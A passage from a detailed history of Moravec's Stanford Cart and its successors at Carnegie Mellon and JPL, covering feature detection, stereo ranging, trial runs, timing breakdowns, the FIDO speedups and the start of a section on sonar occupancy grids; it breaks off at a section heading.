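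Suppose a window of 3 by 3 pixels lies on a vertical edge, with a brightness of 0 in the left column and 10 in the other two. The squared differences between neighboring pixels add up to 300 across the rows, but each pixel is the same as the one below it, so the downward sum is 0. The score is the smallest sum, so it is also 0. If only the four pixels at the lower right have a brightness of 10, as at a corner, the sums are 200 across, 200 down, and 300 and 200 along the diagonals, so the score is 200.

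The operator worked on a half-size copy of the picture, which was quicker and averaged out some of the noise. It kept a window only if no touching or overlapping window scored higher. This spread the 30 or so features the program used across the picture, so most objects were likely to get one or two. If an object got none, the program could plan a route straight through it. Moravec relied on obstacles growing larger in the picture as the Cart came nearer, which gave the operator more chances to pick a point on them.

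The operator also selected some unsuitable points. An edge that ran halfway between two of the operator's four directions scored above zero and was sometimes selected as a corner. The operator also tended to select points where the outline of a near object crossed the edge of a distant one. Such a crossing looks like a corner but isn't at any definite distance from the camera.

The correlator then looked for each feature in the other eight pictures. Comparing an 8 by 8 patch with every position in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 249 × 249 × 64 comparisons of single pixels, or nearly four million. The correlator avoided most of these by using the coarse-to-fine search from the improved horizon tracker. It stored each feature as a series of 6 by 6 excerpts, one from each shrunken copy of the picture. The smallest copy was about 15 by 16 pixels, so one excerpt covered about a seventh of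 the scene. After matching that excerpt, the program searched only 12 by 12 pixels at each finer level. Moravec calculated that five such searches with an 8 by 8 patch take 5 × 81 × 64 comparisons, or about 26,000, which is about 1/150 as many as checking every position.

Starting with the coarse copies also made the search more reliable. A small patch often resembles unrelated parts of a picture, and the coarse copies bring in its surroundings. To score a match, the program subtracted each patch's average brightness from its pixels and calculated

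2 Σab / (Σa² + Σb²)

where a and b are the remaining values of corresponding pixels. Identical patches score 1. If one patch has 10% more contrast than the other, the score is still above 0.99, but if it has twice the contrast the score falls to 0.8. The usual correlation coefficient gives 1 in all three cases. Moravec thought this threw away useful information, because contrast changes little from one picture to the next. He also found his measure cheaper to compute. Even so, the correlator mismatched about 10% of features between pictures taken two feet apart.

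The program dealt with these errors by using all nine pictures together. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate of a feature's distance. Pairs taken farthest apart give the most accurate estimates. The lens covered 60 degrees across 256 pixels, so sliding the camera 52 cm shifted the image of an object 10 metres away by 11 or 12 pixels, and an error of one pixel changed the estimated distance by almost a metre. Between neighbouring pictures, the same object shifted by only one or two pixels.

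The program combined the 36 estimates in one histogram, adding a small bell curve centred on each. The curve was narrower the farther apart the two pictures had been taken. It was larger when the matches were good, and smaller when the feature had also moved up or down, which a sideways slide should not cause. Estimates from correct matches built up a single peak, while those from wrong matches usually scattered. Moravec found that two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to outweigh the errors. If no peak was high enough, the program dropped the feature.

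This gave the positions of objects relative to the Cart. To add them to a map, the program also had to calculate how the Cart had moved since its last stop. It searched the new middle picture for the features it had located at the previous stop and measured their distances again from the new position. This search was much less reliable than the comparison of the nine pictures, because it used only one pair of pictures and the view could shift by a quarter of its width if the Cart turned. The correlator lost many features, and the interest operator supplied new ones to replace them.

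To remove mismatches, the program checked whether features stayed the same distance apart, as stationary objects do. If a chair leg and the corner of a box were 2 metres apart before a lurch, they should be 2 metres apart after it, however the Cart had moved. For every pair of features, the program calculated how much the distance between them had changed and divided the change by the expected error. It added up the results for each feature, deleted the feature with the largest total, and repeated this until ranging errors could explain the remaining changes in distance. It usually kept 10 to 20 features and permanently discarded the rest.

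It calculated the Cart's movement from the survivors by finding the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σ |Rqᵢ + t − pᵢ|² / Uᵢ²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are a feature's positions measured from the old and new stops, and Uᵢ is the uncertainty of the two measurements. For a given rotation, the best shift moves the weighted average of the new positions onto that of the old ones. Finding the rotation was harder, because a rotation in space has three degrees of freedom but its matrix has nine entries. The program solved for the nine entries as if they were independent, forced the result into a proper rotation, and refined it by Newton's method, usually in four or five iterations. If the iterations did not converge, it started again from a random rotation, up to several hundred times. The solution took one or two seconds at worst.

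The map consisted only of feature points, each with a circle showing its uncertainty. The program ignored points close to the floor or higher than the Cart and treated the rest as obstacles. To plan a route, it treated the Cart, which was about a metre square, as a 3-metre circle, then shrank this circle to a point and enlarged every obstacle by the same amount. The shortest route for a point among circles follows the path of a string pulled tight, with straight lines that just touch the circles and arcs that follow their edges.

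With n obstacles, these lines can touch the circles at 4n(n − 1) points, which is 39,600 for the 100 obstacles that the map sometimes held. An exact search took too much time and memory, so the program Moravec used for the Cart recorded whether a route went clockwise or anticlockwise round an obstacle but not exactly where it arrived. In tests with about 50 obstacles, it found the best route about 90% of the time and a slightly longer one otherwise. Moravec also added two imaginary obstacles, one on each side of the Cart, to rule out turns that were too tight for its steering.

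The Cart followed only the first 0.75 metres of the route, because a longer move would have changed the view too much for the correlator. The computer could switch the motors on and off but could not measure the resulting movement. It therefore simulated the move, compared the result with the intended position, and adjusted the commands, usually repeating this process about five times. Under good conditions, the real Cart matched the simulation to within about 20%. The camera then slid along its track again.

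### A week of trials

Moravec had written much of the program years earlier, but the complete system, including the Cart itself, did not work until two weeks before the laboratory moved. He spent one of those weeks fixing small bugs in the newest code and recalibrating the camera and motors, which left one week for serious trials. Rodney Brooks, another student, helped him through these last weeks.

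The computer was free enough for the program only on some weekend mornings and between 2 and 6 a.m. on some nights. At four to six lurches an hour, a four-hour night allowed 16 to 24 lurches, or roughly one attempt at a course. The Cart's video system ran for at most five hours on a full charge, so a 20-metre run could drain the battery.

Moravec recorded five runs that week: two long ones indoors, one outdoors, and two indoors that he abandoned near the start. Computer-controlled cameras filmed the runs, and Marvin Horton supplied camera equipment, including a home-built hydraulic crane.

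In one of the long indoor runs, the Cart weaved past a chair, a large cardboard icosahedron (a solid with 20 triangular faces) and a cardboard tree. After the Cart's first lurch, the program had located all three, along with a refrigerator, and it ignored some pieces of cardboard lying on the floor. About 16 metres into the run, the Cart came to a cluttered wall and backed up several times as the program looked for a way round. Moravec explained in the conference paper *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* that human error had put the destination about a metre behind the wall, so the program could not have reached it. The run also exposed a fault in the program's map, which had begun to drift by the ninth stop. Two stops later, the oldest features were well out of place.

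For the other indoor course, Moravec placed two overlapping rows of obstacles between the Cart and its goal. The front row, about 3 metres from the start, contained a chair, a small potted cypress and a cardboard tree. The program detected the chair at once and the cypress after two moves, but it never detected the cardboard tree and planned a route that would have hit it. Moravec abandoned two runs for this reason. He then put another chair just in front of the cardboard tree, and on the next run the Cart got round the row.

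Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, recalled that he had hoped to film the Cart taking a long, S-shaped path round the ends of the rows, but the program chose a shortcut. The Cart backed up twice to get round the front row, then shuffled forwards and backwards to line itself up with a narrow gap in the row behind. Moravec stopped the run before the Cart could go through, because the battery was running down and other users were slowing the computer.

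Moravec called the two long indoor runs "nearly perfect". That is a fair description of how the Cart avoided obstacles, but it did not reach its destination in either run, and in one it needed an extra chair to get past an object that the program could not detect. His thesis abstract mentions "several" successful 20-metre indoor courses, but the thesis's evaluation describes only these two.

The outdoor run went worse. The program correctly located a chair in front of the Cart and some cardboard obstacles farther off. But after almost every lurch, it calculated that the Cart had moved much less than it had. By the time the Cart was past the chair, the distant obstacles appeared in two places on its map, and together the copies blocked a route that was actually clear.

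When the planned route became too silly, Moravec restarted the program to wipe the map. The restarted program failed to detect a cardboard icosahedron 4 metres from the Cart, and the Cart ran into it. He moved the icosahedron and let the run continue. Near the end, the program detected part of a large cardboard tree just in time, and the Cart squeezed past.

### What went wrong

The program's slowness was one of several faults that together spoiled the outdoor run. Shadows moved by up to half a metre between lurches. This figure is plausible, because the sun's direction changes by nearly 4 degrees in 15 minutes, enough to move the tip of an 8-metre shadow by half a metre. The interest operator often chose the shadows' sharp edges as features, and the program treated everything but the Cart as stationary, so it counted some of the shadows' movement as the Cart's own. A computer that finished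 each lurch in seconds would have removed this problem without any change to the program.

The camera also handled strong sunlight poorly. The white cardboard glared, other parts of the scene were in deep shadow, and most of the rest fell within a narrow band of grey. The digitised pictures had only 64 levels of brightness to cover this range. When the icosahedron filled a tenth of the view, the camera's automatic adjustment darkened the picture so much that the background came out almost black. These conditions left the correlator with fewer good features to follow from one stop to the next.

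The pruning step, which decided which features to discard, was flawed because it ignored the rough prediction of each move that the program had from its simulation. The program used this prediction only later, when it solved for the Cart's movement. The omission did no harm when most of the matches were right, because they outnumbered the wrong ones. When few were right, the program could keep a group of wrong matches that happened to agree and delete the correct ones. Shadow edges may have produced such groups, since shadows on the same ground tend to move in the same direction.

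Moravec later called this a "trivial bug". He fixed it by adding the prediction to the pruning step as an extra, heavily weighted feature, then reran the program on the pictures saved from the outdoor run. Nearly all the position errors disappeared. This is good evidence that the program could have tracked the Cart's movement that day at the same slow speed, with the same moving shadows and bad camera. But he tested the fix on the pictures that had led him to it, and a replay cannot show where the Cart would have gone with a better map. He did not try the fix on the moving Cart because the new quarters were too cramped.

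Moravec thought that sensors on the steering and wheels would "almost certainly" have made the outdoor run a success too. The Cart could not send back their readings, because its radio link carried commands to the Cart and only television pictures back.

The blank cardboard caused a different kind of failure. Moravec had built the trees and rocks to look like drawings from a three-dimensional graphics program, and he came to regard this as "a terrible mistake". The Cart's program detected them reliably from 10 to 15 metres away, where their outlines stood out against a nearly constant background. Close up, the background behind the outlines shifted quickly as the camera moved, and the plain white faces had no features for the interest operator to choose. The program missed these objects about half the time, and when it did detect one, it found only two to four features on it. It never missed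 a chair, and it found five to ten features on a nearby one.

SRI's robot Shakey had worked only among plain blocks. Its programs looked for edges, which are easy to find on such blocks but hard to find in a cluttered room. Moravec suggested combining edge-finding with the Cart's method, but he had not tried this on the Cart, and matching edges would have required more computing.

Each time the Cart hit something, the program had correctly located a few features on it from the nine sliding pictures, but discarded them after failing to match them from one stop to the next. Moravec proposed that the route planner avoid all the features from the latest nine pictures, including those that later failed the pruning test. This simpler change would have prevented the collisions, though the Cart would occasionally have swerved round false features, which would soon have disappeared. Moravec also wanted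 touch sensors, so that the Cart could stop when it hit something and add the point of contact to the map.

More computing speed would therefore have helped directly with the moving shadows and with the indoor run that ended when the battery was low and the computer busy. It would not have made white cardboard easier to detect by the same method, widened the camera's range or corrected the pruning. It might have helped Moravec find the bugs sooner by letting him run more trials. He wrote that the shortage of computer time and the short battery life had severely limited how much he could test and improve the program. But even with a fast computer, he could have tested little before the Cart's hardware began working, only two weeks before the move.

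### Where the fifteen minutes went

In 1983, Moravec wrote that the program spent about five minutes of a typical 15-minute lurch getting the nine pictures into the computer. It spent another five on low-level vision, which included shrinking the pictures and finding and matching features, and the remaining five on the map, the route and diagrams of its own workings. His thesis gave a similar breakdown, with a third of the time spent on pictures and perhaps half of the rest on operations that process large arrays of numbers.

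The pictures took so long because the digitiser often lost its place in the television signal, leaving some pictures with missing lines and others rolled vertically. To get one good picture, the program took 30 in quick succession, compared them, and averaged the largest group that looked alike. The averaging also raised the number of brightness levels from 16 to 64. For each lurch, the program took 270 pictures to make nine good ones, which took about 33 seconds each.

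Taking the pictures cannot account for much of the first five minutes, because an American television camera produces 30 pictures a second. Comparing them may account for more. Thirty pictures form 435 pairs, and each picture has 61,440 pixels. If the program compared every pair in full, it made nearly 27 million pixel comparisons, which would have taken about 27 seconds at the correlator's speed of one a microsecond. Much of the five minutes may therefore also have been computing, done to make up for a bad circuit. Moravec expected a modern digitiser to make the process almost instantaneous.

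The time spent on low-level vision is harder to account for, because Moravec's timings for the main routines add up to far less than five minutes. The interest operator took about 75 milliseconds per picture. The correlator took about 50 milliseconds to find one feature in one picture, so finding 30 features in eight pictures took about 12 seconds (30 × 8 × 0.05). The table adds the other work he listed, with estimates where he gave no timing.

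| Work in one lurch | Time on the KL-10 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features in the middle picture | 0.075 seconds | Moravec's timing |
| Finding 30 features in eight other pictures | 12 seconds | Moravec's timing for one match |
| Finding 30 earlier features in the new middle picture | 1.5 seconds | Moravec's timing for one match |
| Making shrunken copies of nine pictures | about 3 seconds | Estimate of 10 instructions per pixel at 2.5 MIPS |
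| Filtering nine pictures, which the program did only sometimes | about 18 seconds | His 1976 figure for the KA-10, divided by five |

These add up to about 35 seconds, or a little over a tenth of the five minutes. Building the histograms and pruning would add some time, but pruning 30 features involves only 435 pairs. If the program tracked 60 features, twice Moravec's rough figure, the total would still be under a minute.

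Some of the gap was probably due to memory. Moravec wrote in his thesis that the program strained the computer's memory as well as its speed, and that many parts of it worked best with several pictures available at once. A picture with six bits per pixel fills 10,240 of the PDP-10's 36-bit words, and its shrunken copies add about a third. Nine pictures with their copies need about 123,000 words, nearly half of the 262,144 that the processor could address. The program also needed room for its code, the map and the route-planning tables, so it would have had to keep moving data to and from the disk. Moravec's timings for the routines would not include these transfers.

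Other users may explain more of the gap. The thesis gives the 10 to 15 minutes as "real time" on a lightly loaded machine, so they included any time that the KL-10 spent on other people's jobs. But in 1983, Moravec called them 15 minutes of "computer time". If that was literally true, waiting for the disk or for other users explains none of the gap, and the program must have done much more work than his description suggests. It is unclear from his published timings which account is correct.

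The last five minutes are the least well documented. The route planner searched among up to 100 obstacles, and Moravec admitted that he had spent less time optimising the later code. Some of the time went on drawing diagrams, several of which he printed in the thesis. They were not needed for driving, but they gave Moravec the kind of record he needed to find out why the Cart went wrong.

Moravec estimated that known improvements might make the whole program about five times faster. These were a better digitiser, an array processor (a machine that quickly does the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers), a computer that could address more memory, and simple improvements to the code. His estimate is consistent with his breakdown of the running time. Removing the digitising delay would cut 15 minutes to 10. Moving most of the low-level vision to the array processor would leave five or six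 minutes, and doubling the speed of the later code would leave about three.

Only the array processor would have added much computing speed. The other improvements would have cut the time per lurch to about seven and a half minutes. By Moravec's figures, about half the delay therefore came from a faulty digitiser, cramped memory and unpolished code. The share might be larger, because his routine timings explain little of the time spent on low-level vision. In 1983 he said the main obstacles to extending the Cart work were the shortage of computing power and the crude robot hardware, which made even rolling forward a metre difficult.

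Moravec had already cut what he could from the program to make it faster, and he wrote that improvements that would slow it further were "just about out of the question". If each one-metre lurch had taken three minutes, a 20-metre course would have taken about an hour, and he could have tried several runs in one night.

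## Carnegie Mellon's rovers and the speeding up of the Cart's method

After Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon, the US Office of Naval Research gave him a contract in 1981 to develop land robots whose methods might later guide underwater robots. He had blamed the Cart's limits on crude hardware and too little computing power, and the contract was large enough for him to attempt a robot with neither problem. That robot never worked well enough for vision experiments. However, two graduate students in his laboratory, Charles Thorpe and Larry Matthies, rebuilt the Cart's program and made its method many times faster, even on a computer slower than Stanford's KL-10.

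### The CMU Rover

Moravec first thought of a three-wheeled platform that would steer much like the Cart. In *Three Degrees for a Mobile Robot*, Moravec (1984) recalled that a "plodding continuation" of the Cart work had not appealed to him. His office neighbour Hari Asada, who was working on robot arms, persuaded him that a mobile robot could carry an arm and act as its shoulder joint, giving the arm enormous reach. To do this, the robot would have to move sideways as well as forwards, which a vehicle that steers like a car can't do.

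The CMU Rover, which he later named Pluto, was a cylinder about a metre tall and 55 cm across that weighed 90 kilograms. It stood on three wheel units, each with one motor to roll it and another to steer it. The controlling program could turn the robot about any point on the floor by pointing all the wheels so that lines through their axles met there. Each motor shaft had an encoder, a sensor that divided a turn into 4,000 counts, so this robot could measure its own movements.

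Moravec described the rest of the design in 1983. About a dozen small processors would ride on the robot, one for each of the six motors and others for tasks such as estimating its position, watching for collisions and pointing the camera. A VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer of the time, would handle the vision from elsewhere in the building, with help from a specially built digitiser and the ST-100, an array processor that its manufacturer rated at 100 million arithmetic operations a second. He also planned for the robot to open office doors and to come when called. In January 1983 he expected it to make its first moves within months.

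### The plan for a tenfold gain

Moravec hoped that the new equipment and some better algorithms would run the Cart's method at least ten times as fast as before. The Cart had spent 15 minutes on each lurch, in three roughly equal parts of 300 seconds. He expected the new digitiser to take less than a second per picture, so nine pictures would take at most 9 seconds. He expected the array processor to do the low-level vision nearly 100 times faster, in about 3 seconds. If the last part, which maintained the map, planned the route and drew diagrams, stayed the same, the lurch would take

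9 + 3 + 300 = 312 seconds

which is 2.9 times faster than 900 seconds. A tenfold gain means 90 seconds, leaving 78 for the last part, so that code would also have to run about four times faster. Moravec thought the array processor might take over some of it, and he reported that his group had already found faster algorithms for much of the rest.

The VAX made this harder. His laboratory rated it at 1 MIPS, while Earnest rated the KL-10 at 2.5, so the old mapping and planning code would have taken about 750 seconds on the VAX. The whole lurch would then have taken 762 seconds, hardly less than on the Cart. Unless the array processor helped, the code would have had to do its job with about a tenth of the instructions. The plan therefore depended on better programs at least as much as on 100 million operations a second.

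### Pluto, Neptune and Uranus

Pluto broke down in several ways before anyone could use it for vision. The glass disks in its encoders shattered because the shafts shifted and the disks had a clearance of only 0.05 mm. The wheels slipped on slightly uneven floors. Running the motors burned out about one transistor every half hour. Moravec's group eventually traced this to the manufacturer's ratings, which applied at 25°C and fell to a third at 100°C. Each repair meant taking apart the tightly stacked wheel units, which could take weeks for Pat Muir, the student writing a thesis on their control.

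The worst problem remained after these repairs. Pluto drove reasonably well when only one wheel unit had power, but with all three running it "mostly shook and made grinding noises". A robot on a floor can move in only three independent ways: forwards, sideways and by turning. Pluto had six motors for these three movements, and a separate processor controlled each motor to meet its own target. Small mismatches between the processors made the motors pull against each other, as if to stretch or twist the floor. A similar-sized robot at Stanford, which had three motors for its three movements, didn't have this trouble.

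The motor processors were too slow for the control methods that the group had first developed in simulation. Another method, which researchers at Ohio State University had proposed for walking machines, would have continuously calculated the best way to divide effort among the motors, but it needed more computing than anyone could then supply in real time. Muir's work led the group to a method that needed less computing. It combined the readings from all six motors and controlled the robot's three useful movements directly while holding the three useless ones at zero.

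Moravec called it a "strategic error" to make the vision work wait for a vehicle designed to carry an arm. He and his group then built a much simpler robot, Neptune, which was running three months after they started. Neptune was a tricycle about 4 feet long that received power and commands through a cable. It had one processor, compared with Pluto's eight. The motors turned at a speed fixed by the frequency of the mains electricity, so the processor could control how far the robot moved by timing them. Two cameras in fixed positions replaced the Cart's sliding one.

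Moravec (1986) called Neptune "an unqualified success" in *Autonomous Mobile Robots*, the laboratory's annual report for 1985, and described it as the group's workhorse for obstacle avoidance. Neptune also carried a ring of sonar sensors for mapping. Pluto was still unavailable for vision, and the group was using it to study motor control. They were building a third robot, Uranus, to take over Pluto's long-term work. Uranus used four Swedish wheels, which have small rollers set at 45 degrees around their rims. Turning the wheels in different combinations can drive a robot forwards or sideways or spin it on the spot. With four motors for three movements, the motors could work against each other in only one combination, which Moravec called benign. The group was also building an arm for Uranus that would open doors, with a gripper made from a janitor's tool for changing light bulbs.

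Work on Pluto had taken three years. Timed motors and a cable were enough to do the Cart's job, and they needed almost no computing.

### Two pictures instead of nine

While Pluto was out of action, Thorpe and Matthies used stored pictures to develop their version of the Cart's program, which they later ran on Neptune. They called it FIDO, short for "Find Instead of Destroy Objects", and Thorpe described it in his doctoral thesis, *FIDO* (Thorpe, 1984). FIDO followed the same steps as the Cart's program.

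With the Cart's nine pictures, there were usually enough correct matches to outweigh the wrong ones. With two pictures there is only one match per feature, so a wrong match gives a wrong distance and there are no others to check it against. When Thorpe and Matthies first cut the number to two, the program became less reliable. To compensate, they used what they knew about the cameras to rule out most of the wrong places before the search began.

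A feature in the left picture must lie somewhere along a straight line running out from the left camera. That line appears in the right picture as a line called the epipolar line, so the match must be on it. If the cameras sit side by side and point the same way, the epipolar line is the same row of pixels. The program also assumed that no obstacle was nearer than about 1.5 metres, so it only had to search the stretch of the line between the points corresponding to that distance and to infinity.

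In pictures taken by the Cart's camera from opposite ends of its 52 cm track, an object 1.5 metres away would shift by about 77 pixels, and a very distant object would not shift. Searching only the permitted stretch leaves about 77 places where a false match could occur, compared with 61,440 in the whole picture.

Thorpe and Matthies were extending a method that Moravec had already used. When his correlator compared the nine pictures from the slider, it searched only a narrow horizontal band. He found that this saved little time, because the coarse-to-fine search was already quick, but that it prevented mismatches. FIDO also narrowed the search for old features at each new stop, where the Cart had lost many of them. It used the robot's predicted movement to calculate where each known obstacle should appear and searched only around that place.

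The geometric constraints improved results much more than any change of interest operator did. Thorpe (1983), in *An Analysis of Interest Operators for FIDO*, worked out why a simple interest operator made mistakes and built a new one to correct them, but in tests both operators and several others performed almost identically. The laboratory later repeated the comparison with 40 features per picture, and a person judged whether each match was within a pixel or two of the right place. Moravec's operator did slightly better than the rest and only a little worse than features picked by hand.

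In these tests, the better operators led to correct matches for about 60% of features in difficult pictures with no constraints, and over 90% in easier pictures with all of them. Because the pictures also differed, the constraints don't explain the whole gap. Even at 90%, four of 40 features would be matched wrongly. The group judged FIDO by its matches and the accuracy of its motion estimates, and found it as good as the nine-picture system on both. These measures are a weaker test than counting finished courses, although Neptune did cross a large room in under an hour.

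Matthies and Thorpe (1984), in *Experience with Visual Robot Navigation*, also wanted a better way to calculate how the robot had moved. The Cart's program had matched every feature separately and pruned the inconsistent ones afterwards. Bruce Lucas, another researcher in the laboratory, had a method that kept the features consistent from the start by requiring a single movement to account for them all. It guesses the robot's movement, calculates where all the known features would then appear, and compares the brightness of the new picture at those places with the brightness of the features in the old one. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the total difference, beginning with blurred pictures and moving on to sharper ones. At the start of 1986 the group was still adapting the method for FIDO.

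A new route planner replaced the Cart's exact search among circles, which had become very slow when there were many obstacles. It laid a grid over the floor and gave each point a penalty, which was higher near an obstacle or in an area the robot hadn't seen. A standard search found the chain of grid points to the goal with the lowest total penalty. The program then slid each point sideways, a little at a time, until the penalty stopped falling. This smoothed the route's corners and adjusted its position between obstacles. In one example with real data, the sliding took only two rounds.

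### How much faster, and why

FIDO took three to four minutes per step on the VAX, compared with the Cart's 15 minutes, so it was about four or five times faster. It ran on a computer with less than half the KL-10's speed, and it had neither the array processor nor the new digitiser, which was still unfinished in January 1986. Dividing the Cart's 15 minutes by FIDO's processor time of about 35 seconds per step gives a factor of 26, but the Cart's 15 minutes were real time. Moravec's laboratory claimed a factor of ten, which lies between these two figures.

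FIDO's own computing took 35 seconds of a step that lasted three or four minutes, so the VAX spent at least four-fifths of each step on something else. If the Cart's KL-10 lost time in a similar way, that would help explain why Moravec's timings for his vision routines added up to so much less than the five minutes he allotted them.

The program later ran on faster machines. Starting in May 1985, Jill Crisman, a graduate student, moved it to a Sun workstation, tidied its code and adapted it for the Terregator, a large outdoor robot. In 1987 the laboratory ran it on Warp, an experimental computer that Carnegie Mellon had designed for this type of work. Warp's ten linked processors could do 100 million arithmetic operations a second, the speed Moravec had planned to get from the ST-100. *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array Machine* (Clune, Crisman and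 colleagues, 1987) gives the times for each version.

| Change | Time per step | Speed-up | Speed-up due to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's program on the KL-10 to FIDO on the VAX | 15 minutes to 35 seconds | 26 | 0.4 (the VAX was slower) |
| VAX to Sun 3 workstation | 35 to 8.5 seconds | 4.1 | 4.1 at most |
| Sun 3 alone to Sun 3 with Warp | 8.5 to 4.8 seconds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All three | 15 minutes to 4.8 seconds | about 190 | about 3 |

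On these figures, faster computers account for a factor of about 3 and everything else for a factor of more than 60. The computers' share may be even smaller, because the Terregator measured its own movements so well that Crisman, when she moved the program, removed the part that worked them out from the pictures. However, the first row compares the Cart's real time with FIDO's processor time. If that row used FIDO's three to four minutes instead, the gain from everything except the computer would fall to a factor of about 11 for that stage.

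Clune and colleagues explained the speedup in a similar way. They attributed about one factor of ten to better digitisers and motors and another to the constraints that Thorpe and Matthies had added, which together account for a factor of 100 in the 190-fold speedup. They warned that the effect of the hardware was hard to isolate, because Moravec had written his code for maximum speed and the later versions ran under more ordinary conditions. They also found that the most sudden hardware improvement came from replacing a Sun 2 with a Sun 3, a computer anyone could buy.

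The last five minutes of the Cart's processing shrank the most. FIDO took about 3 seconds on the VAX to update its map of obstacles and plan a route, which made it about 100 times faster, even though the VAX was a slower computer than the Cart's. This part of the program would have limited the 1983 plan. Moravec's five minutes had included drawing diagrams, but much of the gain must have come from the new planner and a simpler map.

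Warp was also a test of the 1983 plan to speed up low-level vision with a powerful array machine. It ran the interest operator in 0.1 seconds, compared with one second on the Sun 3. But Warp did not speed up sorting the results and choosing the best features, so the total time for picking features fell only from 1.6 seconds to 0.5. Matching was also held back, because an ordinary processor had to rearrange patches of the pictures before Warp could use them, and an early version of the compiler forced the program to process 50 features when it usually needed about 25. Route planning took 0.7 seconds with or without Warp. The team never found Warp's processors short of computing power, and estimated that overlapping some of the jobs would cut the step to 3.2 seconds.

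With Warp, the robot no longer stopped to compute but moved continuously at about a tenth of a metre per second. At that speed it would cover the Cart's 20-metre course in a little over three minutes instead of five hours.

These results count against Moravec's belief that the Cart was slow mainly because its computer was. A program that did roughly the same job ran several times faster on a weaker computer, once its programmers had better cameras and motors and used more of what they knew about the geometry. McCarthy could have claimed this as evidence that ideas mattered more than computing power, though the ideas were modest. Geometers had understood the epipolar line long before robots existed, and Moravec had used part of the idea himself.

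Two of Moravec's arguments still hold. One is that slow computers slow down research. Clune and colleagues made the same complaint about programs that take minutes to produce a result, because researchers can't test many changes in a day or easily try such programs on a moving robot. Thorpe and Matthies could test a constraint much faster than Moravec could in 1979, and it is hard to say how much sooner he would have found the same speedups on a faster computer.

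The other concerns how much a robot sees. FIDO, like the Cart, knew the distances of only a few dozen points and treated everything between them as empty. In 1986 Moravec attributed this sparseness mainly to the amount of computing that more points would require. FIDO reduced the computing by using two pictures instead of nine, but not by enough for a robot to know the shape of everything in front of it, which would require matching thousands of points.

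### Stereo in two seconds

Matthies took up this larger job at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that builds planetary robots. By 1991 his stereo system was estimating a distance for every pixel of a small picture, and a vehicle was using it to drive itself across open country. His paper *Stereo vision for planetary rovers* describes these as the first autonomous cross-country drives to use stereo vision with all the computing on board. The longest drive covered 100 metres.

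The system had two cameras pointing the same way, so that each point of the scene appeared on the same row in both pictures. To align the cameras, somebody aimed them at a striped target and turned them until the stripes cancelled out on a display of one picture subtracted from the other. The program compared a window of about 7 by 7 pixels around each pixel in one picture with windows at a range of positions along the same row of the other. At each position it added up the squared differences in brightness, and the position with the smallest total gave the shift and therefore the distance. It also calculated a measure of confidence in each result.

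In their patent, *Near real-time stereo vision system*, Anderson and Matthies explained how they made this fast enough for a vehicle. They shrank each picture from 480 by 512 pixels to 60 by 64 before searching for matches. Each halving of the width and height made the search eight times smaller, because a quarter of the pixels remained and each had half as many possible shifts, so three halvings made it 512 times smaller. The system then took about 2 seconds per pair of pictures, or 3 to 4 seconds if it also made neighbouring pixels consistent.

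If the search took most of those 2 seconds, the same computer would have needed about 17 minutes to search the full-size pictures in this way, slightly longer than the Cart's lurch. A coarse-to-fine search would have been quicker. Matthies gained speed by giving up detail, since each pixel of the small picture covered 64 of the original. This was worthwhile for avoiding rocks and ditches, but small or distant objects would disappear, and a one-pixel error in the shift caused a distance error about eight times as large as it would have in the full-size picture.

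Some of the speed came from commercial image-processing boards, which shrank the images and applied a high-pass filter to reduce the effect of differences in overall brightness between the two cameras. At the speed Moravec gave for such a filter in 1976, the KA-10 would have needed about 75 seconds to filter one full-size pair. The boards prepared six pairs a second, about 450 times faster, and made the shrunken copies as well. Moravec had argued in 1976 that circuits wired for a single job would need far less hardware than general-purpose computers, and this was true of the boards.

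The matching ran on a Motorola 68020, the ordinary microprocessor also used in the Sun 3. Anderson and Matthies estimated that moving much of the matching onto the boards too would cut the faster version's running time to well under a second. The stereo program thus combined all the remedies that had been in dispute since the 1970s. It used geometry to narrow the search, lowered the resolution to narrow it further, and used fast hardware for the processing that every pixel needed.

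JPL continued to use stereo vision for planetary robots. Goldberg, Maimone and Matthies (2002), in *Stereo Vision and Rover Navigation Software for Planetary Exploration*, described the software for the two rovers that NASA was preparing to land on Mars in 2004. The rovers would use their cameras to detect hazards ahead of them.

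## Occupancy grids built from sonar

In 1983 Moravec's laboratory accepted a contract from Denning Mobile Robotics, a small company, to navigate robots that carried inexpensive sonar sensors instead of cameras. The Cart's method, which Thorpe and Matthies were then speeding up, could not do this. Moravec and Alberto Elfes, a graduate student, divided the floor into small squares and had a program estimate how likely each one was to contain something, producing a map of the kind now usually called an occupancy grid. The program ran on a VAX, as FIDO did, but used about a tenth of the computing. Its map covered a whole room, while FIDO's had a few dozen points.

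### A distance without any vision

Polaroid had developed the sensor to focus its cameras automatically. The sensor sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo. An echo from 10 feet away returns after about 18 milliseconds. Turning that time into a distance takes one multiplication, without the searching that stereo ranging needs.

Moravec and Elfes wrote *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* in 1984 and presented it at a robotics conference in March 1985. They said that stereo systems produced sparse maps mainly because of the computation required. Their laboratory's fastest stereo system took 30 to 60 seconds of VAX time for each one-metre step. They mounted 24 of the Polaroid sensors in a ring on Neptune, 15 degrees apart and 31 inches above the floor. A small Z80 microprocessor fired the sensors, timed the echoes and sent the distances to the VAX. The sensors worked from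 0.9 to 35 feet, with an error of about 1%.

The sonar sensors measured direction much less accurately than distance. The beam spreads over about 30 degrees, and the sensor gives the distance to the nearest thing inside it that returns an echo. At 10 feet the beam is more than 5 feet wide, so a reading of 10 feet could come from a chair leg near either edge. The Cart's program and FIDO needed points with definite positions, which a sonar reading can't supply. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, a short retrospective, describes the solution as mapping locations rather than objects.

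Some readings were wrong. A smooth wall reflects ultrasound as a mirror reflects light, so a pulse that strikes it at an angle bounces away. The sensor then receives no echo, or one that took a longer route, and the reading is too long. The program discarded readings close to the sensor's maximum range, because many came from such reflections, and readings below its minimum, which were usually glitches. It averaged several readings from each sensor, and if they clustered around two distances, as when one object stands behind another, it kept an average for each cluster. Discarding the long readings slightly reduced the robot's sensing range, so the program kept them when the readings as a whole indicated a very large open space.

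### One reading on the grid

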